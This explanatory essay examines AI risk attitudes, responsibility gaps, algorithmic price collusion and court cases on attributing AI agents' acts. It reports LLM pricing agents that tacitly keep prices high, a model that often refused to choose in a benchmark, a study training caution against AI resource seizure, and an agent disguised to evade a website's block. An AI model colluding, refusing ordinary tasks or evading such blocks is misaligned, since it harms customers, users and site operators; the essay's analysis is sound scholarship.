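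Suppose the shop's manager cares only about the year's profit. Over a hundred hours, the safe price earns €7,600, while the riskier one earns €10,000 on average and has only a 0.6% chance of earning less than €7,600. The manager should therefore want a risk-neutral program for hourly prices, as the vendor does. Thoma allows in a footnote that even a low-level agent may face some risks often enough for neutrality to make sense.

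The case is different if the program can also order stock and one bad order could bankrupt the shop. The vendor sees a thousand such orders and can be confident of the total, but the manager may get only one. Profits at other shops won't pay this shop's debts, so the manager has good reason not to rely on the vendor's average, even if it is correct.

### How many agents are there?

Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, questions the assumption so far that the cars are separate systems with a shared design. Cars of the same make may receive the same software updates, based partly on data from one another, which makes it awkward to say that each contains its own agent. Yet owners may expect their car to put their safety first or keep their location private, and they may not buy one that doesn't. Conitzer calls the problem of deciding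 where one artificial agent ends and another begins *identity design*.

If the whole fleet is one agent, that agent faces all million encounters, and Thoma's argument for risk neutrality applies to it directly. If each car is its owner's agent, each of those agents may face only one encounter. But designers can choose how to divide the system into agents, so they can't use the division to determine whom the system ought to serve. They have to decide that first, or at least at the same time.

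They also needn't draw the same boundary for every purpose. Conitzer suggests that cars could share all their data while making selfish decisions, or make altruistic decisions while sharing little data. By the same logic, a fleet could pool its data to estimate the chance of a crash and let each owner decide how cautiously to act on the estimate.

Even selfish choices are harder to analyse when systems run identical software. Conitzer imagines two cars of the same make passing each other. Each does better by driving aggressively, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both drove defensively. Under the standard theory, each should drive aggressively if they are separate agents. But because they run the same algorithm and are sure to make the same choice, driving defensively seems right in some way. Conitzer doesn't think any existing decision theory handles this satisfactorily.

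A language model may serve millions of users at once, so its default attitude to risk is a high-level choice, whether or not anyone made it deliberately. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and varied the certain payment they could take instead. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, which is risk averse. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which the paper counts as risk neutral. The paper found that newer models are generally closer to neutral because they more often calculate the average payout and maximise it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were exceptions, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

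Most people are more risk averse than the newer models. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments in which between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the stakes. A risk-neutral model will therefore often take chances that its user wouldn't. However, the benchmark used only even odds, so we can't infer from it how these models would respond to a 0.1% chance of killing two people.

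Designers may also have their own reasons to want caution. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to be risk averse about money, computing power and other resources under their control. They reason that a system with bad goals would then rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than gamble on seizing much more. They wanted the models to be only moderately risk averse, choosing a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100 but a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

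This is caution about what the system itself stands to gain or lose, whereas Thoma is concerned with the risks it takes for other people. Training a system to have the first kind of caution may also give it the second. The two Gemma models also became more cautious in choices about saving lives and about money for a user, though less so than in choices about computing time. A rescue centre that used such a model might save the one person for certain because the model's developer, worried about a rebellion, had trained it to be cautious.

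## Who is responsible for what the system does

A customer who paid €90 for a kettle during the boil-water notice wants a refund and wants someone to answer for the price. The manager truthfully tells her that nobody at the shop chose it. The vendor says its program worked as advertised and learned from the shop's own sales. The program itself can't pay a refund. If everyone took reasonable care, it may seem that nobody is responsible.

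Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would make this situation common. In his example, you are at fault if you burn down your house with an ordinary candle, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes. Instructions, whether written or widely understood, tell users what a product will do and so pass control of it from the maker to them, but nobody can write such instructions for a machine that keeps changing its own rules.

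One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing him to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so we can't call each one a defect.

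With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. People have enough control over a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. Nobody can predict what some learning machines will do.
4. So no person is responsible for what those machines do.
5. The machines aren't responsible either.
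6. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias focuses mainly on premise 3. He describes neural networks, whose designers can't inspect what the networks have learned, and genetic programming, in which simulated evolution writes the program. He thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap. People who see a system as an extension usually reject premise 1 or 2, while those who see it as an agent can reject premise 5.

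### Responsibility without prediction

*Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson 2014) reviews several replies to Matthias. Santoro and others reject premise 1 because we already hold people responsible for things they couldn't control. Under strict liability, for instance, a company may have to pay for harm even if it took every precaution. Nagenborg and others argue that engineers have a professional duty to answer for dangerous products. These replies would satisfy a customer who wants her €90 back, but they are less satisfying if she wants to know who wronged her, because a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong.

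Premise 2 looks weaker. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street can't predict whom the bricks will hit, but is plainly responsible when they hit somebody. The €90 kettle was foreseeable in the same rough way. Matthias dismisses this kind of general knowledge because a statistic about lifts doesn't guarantee that any one lift will work properly. But we don't usually need a guarantee to call someone careless. He also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, which narrows the responsibility gap.

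Johnson replies that any gap would result from human choices, not from the technology. People decide whether to release a machine that nobody can control, and they decide separately whether anyone will answer for it. A town could allow self-learning pricing programs and still require every shop to explain its prices and accept liability for them. We can therefore always appoint somebody to answer for a machine, but the appointment may not be fair, which was Matthias's worry.

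Some philosophers look to supervision as a fairer basis for responsibility. They accept that a self-driving car is a limited kind of agent, since it pursues a destination and follows traffic rules, but they deny that it acts alone, because people set its destination, watch how it performs, and can stop or update it. If the manager asks an eight-year-old nephew to stick price labels on the kettles, the nephew does all the work, but the manager answers for the labels. On this view, people and machines collaborate in a similar way, and whoever starts and supervises the work is responsible for it, even if they can't predict every step.

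To find the person responsible, we can ask who set the goal, who can stop the system, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands roughly how it works. At the kettle shop, the manager chose profit as the goal and can switch the program off, but the vendor understands the learning rule and can change it. We therefore find two people, and still don't know how to divide the responsibility between them. Critics also doubt that a program can collaborate at all, and think it simpler to say that people are responsible for how they use a tool. The view isn't meant for systems that nobody can stop or update, so it allows that nobody may be responsible for what those systems do.

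### Could the program answer for itself?

In 2021 List approached the problem through group agents. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. If we hold only individuals responsible, some responsibility seems to be missing. We can avoid this by holding the company itself responsible, as an agent in its own right.

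List thinks AI systems could produce the same kind of shortfall. People may be responsible for operating a system, authorising its use or designing it, but he sees no guarantee that these responsibilities will add up to what we would assign to a human who did the same thing. He compares the designer to a parent, who helped make an adult child who they are but isn't normally responsible for what the child does. He accepts that a gap is possible but doesn't accept all of Matthias's argument for it, because he doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators.

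The same harm may not always carry the same total responsibility. If a clerk deliberately charged frightened customers €90, we would blame the clerk for greed. There may be less wrongdoing when careful people use a program that charges the same price, even though the customers pay just as much.

List warns against calling something responsible just to fill a gap in responsibility. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does, even when people can't be blamed for all of it. He proposes that an entity is fit to bear responsibility only if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls its choices. A well-run company can meet these conditions, because we can challenge its decisions and its ethics committee can change them. He thought the AI systems of 2021 could not, but he saw no reason in principle why later ones couldn't.

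The repricing program can't bear responsibility, since its two estimates contain nothing about fairness. A current language model is a harder case because it can discuss whether €90 is a fair price and lower it when a customer gives a good reason, which resembles what List asks of companies. But even if the model were fit to bear responsibility, someone else would have to pay any fine.

His proposed rule allows for this. Regulators would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems were fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives took on full responsibility, perhaps backed by insurance. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that transferring responsibility to representatives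 works only if we already have good rules about when groups are responsible, in which case AI needs no special rule.

### Programs that learn not to compete

The €90 kettle involved one program, one manager and one vendor. Responsibility is harder to assign when several programs together produce a result that none could have produced alone. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products. In each period, each firm's program picks one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The competitive price here is the one at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price if they competed only once.

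The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate. Each sees only the two prices from the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs, and for each pair the program keeps an estimate of how good each of its 15 prices would be, or 3,375 estimates in all. After every period it updates one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

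In this method, called *Q-learning*, the learning rate α is the weight given to new information and δ is the weight given to the future. The kettle program that averages its old estimate with the latest hour's profit has an α of one half and a δ of zero, so it ignores the future. Calvano and colleagues usually set δ at 0.95. Their programs choose at random at first and experiment less over time. A session ends when neither program's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

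The researchers measured the result on a scale from competition to monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The simulations covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. It fell as more firms joined the market but was still substantial with three or four.

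High prices don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to find the best price. Economists call it collusion only when firms keep prices high because each expects to lose from a cut. Suppose two shops charge €32 for a kettle that costs them €20, and each sells five an hour and earns €60. If one charges €31, it sells all ten and earns €110, a gain of €50. The other shop then cuts its price, and for three hours both charge €22 and each earns only €10 an hour, before prices return to €32. The first shop has gained €50 once and lost €50 in each of the next three hours.

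Loss when δ is 0.95: 50 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) = €135  
Loss when δ is 0.35: 50 × (0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³) = €26

A program therefore keeps its price unchanged if it gives enough weight to future profits, and cuts it to gain the €50 if it doesn't. Calvano and colleagues found the same pattern in their programs, which learned to punish price cuts for a limited time and then gradually return to high prices. When the researchers lowered δ, the weight on future profits, to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. The gain was also small when the programs couldn't remember past prices.

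With middling settings, however, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle into stable behaviour, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier than that, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the timescale is an open issue. *Artificial Collusion*, a more sceptical analysis published in *Management Science*, finds that Q-learning reaches collusive strategies only on timescales that don't matter to a firm, and criticises the assumption that competitors are committed to the same algorithm.

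### Language models that avoid price wars

A language model is already trained, so it doesn't need 97 years of training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of competing firms in the same kind of market. Each run lasted 300 periods, equivalent to twelve and a half days of hourly pricing. In every period, each model received its firm's costs, sales and profits, both firms' recent prices, and its own notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating, avoiding price wars, or who or what was setting the other firm's prices.

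The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. The first repeated that the model should not do anything that undermined profit. The second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to a monopoly's. The models given the first version already had the information that lower prices bring more sales, so the sentence about sales in the second version didn't work by adding new information.

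To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues looked at the models' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and about 60% of these came from models told to protect profit. The researchers then rewound some runs, replaced a model's notes with ones recommending that it avoid a price war, and let the model continue. It set substantially higher prices than before. Because only the notes had changed, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. It shows that worry about price wars was one cause of the high prices, but there may have been others.

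GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with the much more capable GPT-5.2. Models can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models did this without communicating directly, each specialising in different products.

Suppose two kettle shops use language models to set prices, and their prices rise. Each manager gave the program an ordinary instruction to make a profit. Treating each program as an extension of its manager leaves out the coordination between the programs. Treating the manager as a supervisor has a similar problem, because each manager supervises one program and nobody supervises both. A manager who checks the accounts will see that the program is doing well, but not that it is coordinating with the other shop's program.

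This case supports Matthias better than his own example of the lift, but how well depends on what people know. In 2020 a manager who wrote "do not undermine profitability" could hardly have guessed that the phrase would help keep a rival's prices high. A vendor selling such a system today can consult published experiments and run its own before each release. As researchers learn more about what groups of programs tend to do, it becomes harder to plead ignorance, even if nobody can predict any particular price. List's approach adds less here, because the customers paid the shops and it would be odd to look for compensation anywhere else.

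### From messenger to independent machine

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke distinguish four scenarios, each with less human involvement in the coordination than the one before. The table applies them to the three kettle shops and gives the usual position in American competition law.

| Scenario | What happens at the kettle shops | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | The managers agree to charge €35 and set their programs to do it | Illegal price-fixing |
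| Hub and spoke | All three give private data to one vendor, whose program recommends their prices | Illegal if it amounts to an unlawful agreement, which may be hard to show |
| Predictable agent | Each manager separately buys a program that matches every price cut, expecting the others to do the same | Usually legal without an agreement |
| Autonomous machine | Each manager asks for profit, and the programs learn to avoid price wars | Probably legal without an agreement, but largely untested |

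Responsibility is easy to assign in the messenger case, and doing so needs no theory of artificial agency, because the software only carries out what people have agreed. In 2015, for example, an American poster seller agreed to plead guilty to fixing prices on Amazon with the help of pricing algorithms.

RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is the best-known hub-and-spoke case. The US Justice Department and several states sued the company in 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to help them keep rents high. A settlement that the department proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using competitors' private data to work out current rents, and would require any private data used to train its models to be at least a year old. These terms limit the information that connects the landlords, whether or not anyone can prove what each landlord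 intended.

States have begun to legislate as well. In 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents through software that coordinates the prices of several owners. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that competitors share in any industry. Among other things, it forbids coercing a business into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. Both laws mainly target shared pricing software. They would be much harder to apply to three shops with three different programs that had each learned not to change prices.

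Those shops are difficult to hold liable because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, competition policy typically targets explicit agreements. Two human managers who keep their prices high for fear of a price war, and never discuss it, generally break no law. Fish and colleagues cite research in which managers with stronger cognitive skills favoured this strategy. Diamantis's parity principle attributes to a company the mental states it would have if employees had done the program's job, so it would seem to clear the shops.

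There is a case for treating programs more strictly than clerks. In the example of the €32 kettles, a price cut earned an extra €50 because the rival responded after an hour. If the rival were a person who checked prices once a day, the cut would earn 24 × €50, or €1,200, and three hours of low prices would be a small cost. Fast programs therefore make undercutting less attractive, even if the sellers have made no agreement. A legislator could reasonably limit how quickly programs may react to each other without first deciding whether they are agents.

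Authorities may also consider what a company did to understand its software. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said that a company can't claim to have a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he added. Matthias treats a failure to understand a machine as a reason not to blame its user, whereas Glad treats it as something the company should have put right. A speech isn't a court ruling, but this one suggests that not understanding the software will be a poor defence.

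### Hiding behind the program

People who can avoid blame by pointing to a program have a reason to do so. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this *agency laundering*, by analogy with money laundering. They imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject without angering its teachers. The head appoints a committee whose members all dislike the subject, then tells the teachers that the committee decided.

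On their definition, people launder their agency when they are morally responsible for something, give someone or something else a part in causing the outcome, and present that other party as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability. Doing so must also obscure their own part, so that they fail to account properly for the outcome. Delegation alone isn't laundering. If the head appointed the same committee out of a real commitment to democracy, the head would only have to explain the decision to delegate.

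Rubel and colleagues use the ride-hailing company Uber to show what counts as agency laundering and what doesn't. Its app reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings target, and sends them a new passenger before they have dropped off the last one. Drivers may find this manipulative, but Uber has openly described these practices as incentives, so they don't count as laundering. The app also tells drivers when Uber expects demand to push up fares. If enough drivers respond, the higher fares disappear, and a driver who has travelled across town may earn only the normal rate. Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick said of these higher fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber designed the fare system and sent the message that brought the drivers there, so Rubel and colleagues conclude that it laundered its agency.

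Their case from Houston, Texas, has more serious consequences. The city's school district used a scoring system called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss, and defended it as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Even a reliable measure wouldn't show how much of that progress was due to a particular teacher, and the American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on test scores. Teachers also couldn't easily check their scores, because recalculating one meant recalculating all of them. The district told teachers that they were ineffective when it should have explained why it relied on these scores.

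The manager of the kettle shop would be laundering agency by saying "The algorithm sets our prices according to the market" without mentioning the goal it was given or the lack of a maximum price. Appealing to a responsibility gap can also launder agency. Rubel and colleagues adapt an example from Matthias in which a robot toy knocks over a child. If the manufacturer didn't test for this and then says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the accident, it diverts attention from its decision to sell the toy. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether there are any genuine responsibility gaps.

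The idea is of limited use for settling who is responsible, because its definition assumes that someone already is. We have to know what the manager owes customers before we can say that the manager's explanation falls short. Rubel and colleagues also leave open how far laundering has to be intentional. This matters in the shop's case because the manager may sincerely believe that the market set the €90 price.

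Companies may also have legal reasons to explain little. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advised businesses in 2023 not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might interpret it as a signal to competitors. A competition lawyer could therefore see an invitation to collude in an explanation that would reassure customers.

### Blaming the nearest person

A person can also be blamed too much. Madeleine Elish, a researcher whose work Rubel and colleagues discuss, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a complex system despite having had little control over what it did. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, but here the person takes the blame and protects the system. Rubel and colleagues give the example of someone in a self-driving car who is supposed to take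 over in an emergency but has too little time to react.

Suppose that after the complaints about the €90 kettle, the manager hires an assistant to approve every price. With 2,000 prices to check every hour, the assistant has 1.8 seconds for each. When the next absurd price gets through, the log will record that a person approved it. Ben Wagner, whom Rubel and colleagues also cite, lists other reasons why such approval may mean little: people approve out of habit, or they lack the training to know when they shouldn't.

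The supervision view can go wrong here if we apply it carelessly, because two of its questions seem to point to the assistant, who monitors the program and can stop any price. But the manager decided how many prices one person would check, and could have set the program to send the assistant only those more than twice the usual price. That might be three or four on a normal day, which would leave plenty of time to notice a €90 kettle and ring the water company.

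## How courts and statutes attribute a system's acts

If the customer who paid €90 for her kettle goes to court, the judge will ask whether somebody did something that a particular law names, rather than who is responsible for the price in general. That act might be making a false statement or agreeing prices with a competitor. If software did it, the court has to decide whose act it was. In a recent American case about a program that shops, lawyers and judges considered all three possible answers: the user's, the company's and the program's own.

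### A browser that shops

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer like any other browser. It also has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Suppose a user tells the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. The court's description, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), and the account in Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) give these steps:

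1. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows.
2. It sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse them and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser carries out the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the *user-agent string*. Perplexity chose not to use it to identify its AI agent, the Comet Assistant, so Amazon couldn't easily block the agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without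 authorisation.

Amazon saw the Assistant as an extension of Perplexity because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the store. Perplexity saw it as an extension of the user. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a user's address, and argued that its own computers had never accessed Amazon's.

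In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, she found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed the accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, her order defined an AI agent as something that can act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" on behalf of any user. Although the definition mentioned the program's independence and the user's instructions, she attributed the access to the company that made the program. Perplexity appealed, and Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the appeals court suspended the order before it could take effect.

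The appeal judges were unsure how to describe the situation at the June hearing. Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung as suggesting that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

### Whose tool?

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned Chesney's order. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove its hacking claims because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

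The judges began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. They took "whoever" to mean a person, and the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person" under the statute. They also relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or part of one. They reasoned that the user entered Amazon's system, because the user's browser communicated with it.

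Calling the Assistant a tool rules out treating it as an agent, at least under this statute, but doesn't settle whose tool it is. The judges cited a definition of "whoever" that includes corporations (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity could therefore have been the person who accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as its tool, but the route the data took counted against this reading.

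The judges also applied the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports their worry that if Perplexity committed a crime through the Assistant's visits, its users might be criminally liable for helping. They doubted that Congress had intended this.

The judges' treatment of the California law is less convincing. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, and also covers people who cause someone else's access. The judges concluded that the user was still the one accessing Amazon, but a company whose servers send a browser its next instructions seems to cause at least some of the input.

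The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a "new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant on other grounds, such as tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs). According to ZwillGen, they also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself count as accessing a website. They didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. Because the appeal concerned only a temporary order, they ruled on what Amazon was likely to prove.

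A less specific request would test their reasoning. Suppose a user types "buy me a cheap kettle" and the Assistant picks Amazon. The statute requires intentional access, but this user may not have thought of Amazon. Arguably she meant to visit whichever shops the Assistant chose, but not if she had told it to stay away from Amazon and it went there anyway. In that case, Perplexity's servers still wouldn't have accessed Amazon's computers, and the Assistant isn't a person, so perhaps nobody would have broken this law. That may be acceptable in a criminal statute against hacking, since not every unwanted visit has to be a crime, but it would be harder to accept if the Assistant had emptied someone's bank account.

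### If the browser ran on the company's servers

Chesney's distinction between the user's permission and the website's has a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage their accounts on several social networks. Users let it into their Facebook accounts, and it caused promotional messages to be sent through Facebook. Facebook told it to stop, but it carried on. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the ruling means that a platform can shut out a third party even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and that anyone who carries on after being told to stop breaks the CFAA.

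This seems very similar to Perplexity's position. The judges in August distinguished the two cases because the earlier court had focused on authorisation and simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. They also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal*, about a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that, but neither BrandTotal's own servers nor Perplexity's entered the platforms' systems.

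If Perplexity moved Comet to its own servers and sent users only a picture of the screen, a user would type the same request and receive the same kettle, but a Perplexity computer would be exchanging data with Amazon. Ropes & Gray thinks an agent that contacts a website's servers directly might lead to a different result. Judge Tung's analogy would also fit better, because Perplexity would be using the customer's key from its own premises. If a court held that Perplexity had accessed Amazon, Amazon's earlier warning would be very important under *Power Ventures*.

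The result still wouldn't be certain. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, which let customers record television programmes on its equipment instead of on a box at home. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. So a court can attribute an act to a user even when somebody else owns the machine. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* identifies the same idea in a much older case about Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and in the Perplexity ruling: a person is liable only if some human choice connects them with what the machine did.

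There is some reason for a law about breaking into computers to consider where a browser runs. A company that runs a million customers' browsers may hold a million open logins, and one break-in could expose them all. But Perplexity already receives screenshots that may show private account pages, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Basing the rule on location also lets companies choose whichever design the law favours, even if the choice makes no difference to the website or the user.

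Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime, offers a test that doesn't depend on location. In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, published before the ruling, he argues that someone who borrows a password shares its owner's authorisation only while acting as the owner's agent. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect students' homework, and he says she was legally acting in his place when she did so. But a man named Rich, who paid a customer's employee for a password to the loan website LendingTree, used it for his own profit, so he had no more authorisation than someone who had stolen it.

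Under Kerr's test, the helper does enter the account, and the result depends on whose purposes it serves. The Assistant passes if it finds the kettle its user wants, wherever the browser runs. The result would be less clear if Perplexity took payments from sellers and steered users towards their kettles. Courts applying the test would therefore have to examine how a system weighs its principals' interests, which is harder to establish than which computer contacted Amazon.

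### After August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but the lawsuit continued in Chesney's court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that later that month Amazon filed a revised complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. An error about how the system works could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on which computers communicated with which.

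At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent made by Meta. According to the message to shoppers that Constantin quotes, an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This argument does not depend on hacking law, and it fits the view that the agent is the customer's tool. The Ninth Circuit had said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. If sending Muse to Amazon is the customer's own act, the customer may be the one who breaks the agreement, so a ruling that protects an agent's maker can leave its users more exposed to liability.

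In November Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the revised complaint. Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, reports that the judge thought at least one claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable. Such a claim doesn't depend on a theory of AI agents, because a company is generally responsible for its employees' work. On December 1, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the latest ruling dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

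Two Comet users have also gone to court, alleging in a suit filed on November 27 that the browser kept recording the addresses of websites they visited after they had switched the recording off. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that they are suing Perplexity under federal and Californian privacy laws. Although the program runs on the users' computers, it would be strange to say that they were recording themselves, because they had told it to stop. It can be right to attribute the browser's acts both to the user and to the company, because a user can shop with the browser while the company collects data through it.

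### What a chatbot promises

Courts in other fields have often attributed a program's acts to the company that uses it. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after the journey. He applied after flying and received no discount.

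In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its information was correct, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

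Air Canada would probably have lost even if the tribunal had treated the chatbot like an employee, since companies are usually responsible for what their staff tell customers. To avoid liability, the airline needed the chatbot to be an agent acting on nobody else's behalf. The tribunal also did not need to know how the program had produced its answer. If the kettle shop's chatbot promised a refund to everyone who paid €90, a court could apply the same reasoning without examining any code.

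### Contracts that no one read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 US states have adopted, covers contracts made by automated systems. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew about it. If a customer's purchasing program accepts a shop's offer while she is asleep, she can't escape the contract just because she didn't know about it.

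The law's official commentary treats an "electronic agent", despite the name, as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A federal law of 2000 is less definite. Under that law, a contract isn't invalid merely because electronic agents made it, provided that their actions are legally attributable to the person who would be bound, but the law doesn't specify when they are attributable.

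The model law also protects people who make mistakes. If a customer ordering a kettle types 11 instead of 1 and the shop's program gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel the order, as long as she tells the shop promptly, returns the kettles as instructed and hasn't benefited from them. The rule applies only to errors she makes herself, so it wouldn't cover one made by her own purchasing program.

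A Singapore court had to decide what happens when programs trade at an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software written mainly by one of its directors. He had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, for when market data ran short. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut off much of the data, and B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

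In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, but most of the judges held that when a program always gives the same output for the same input, the relevant knowledge is its programmer's. They asked whether he had known, while writing the program or at any time before the trades, that only somebody making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. They found that he hadn't. They also held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contract, so the trades stood.

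One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and in his view that trader would have thought something had gone badly wrong.

Suppose a fault makes the repricing program offer kettles at 12 cents instead of the usual €30, and a bargain hunter's program buys 500 of them. On the majority's approach, much depends on why the programmer told the program to buy anything under a euro. If the programmer wanted to find clearance sales, the shop may have to deliver, but if the programmer wanted to profit from other people's errors, the shop has a good case for cancelling. On Mance's approach, the bargain hunter could hardly keep the kettles, whatever the programmer had intended.

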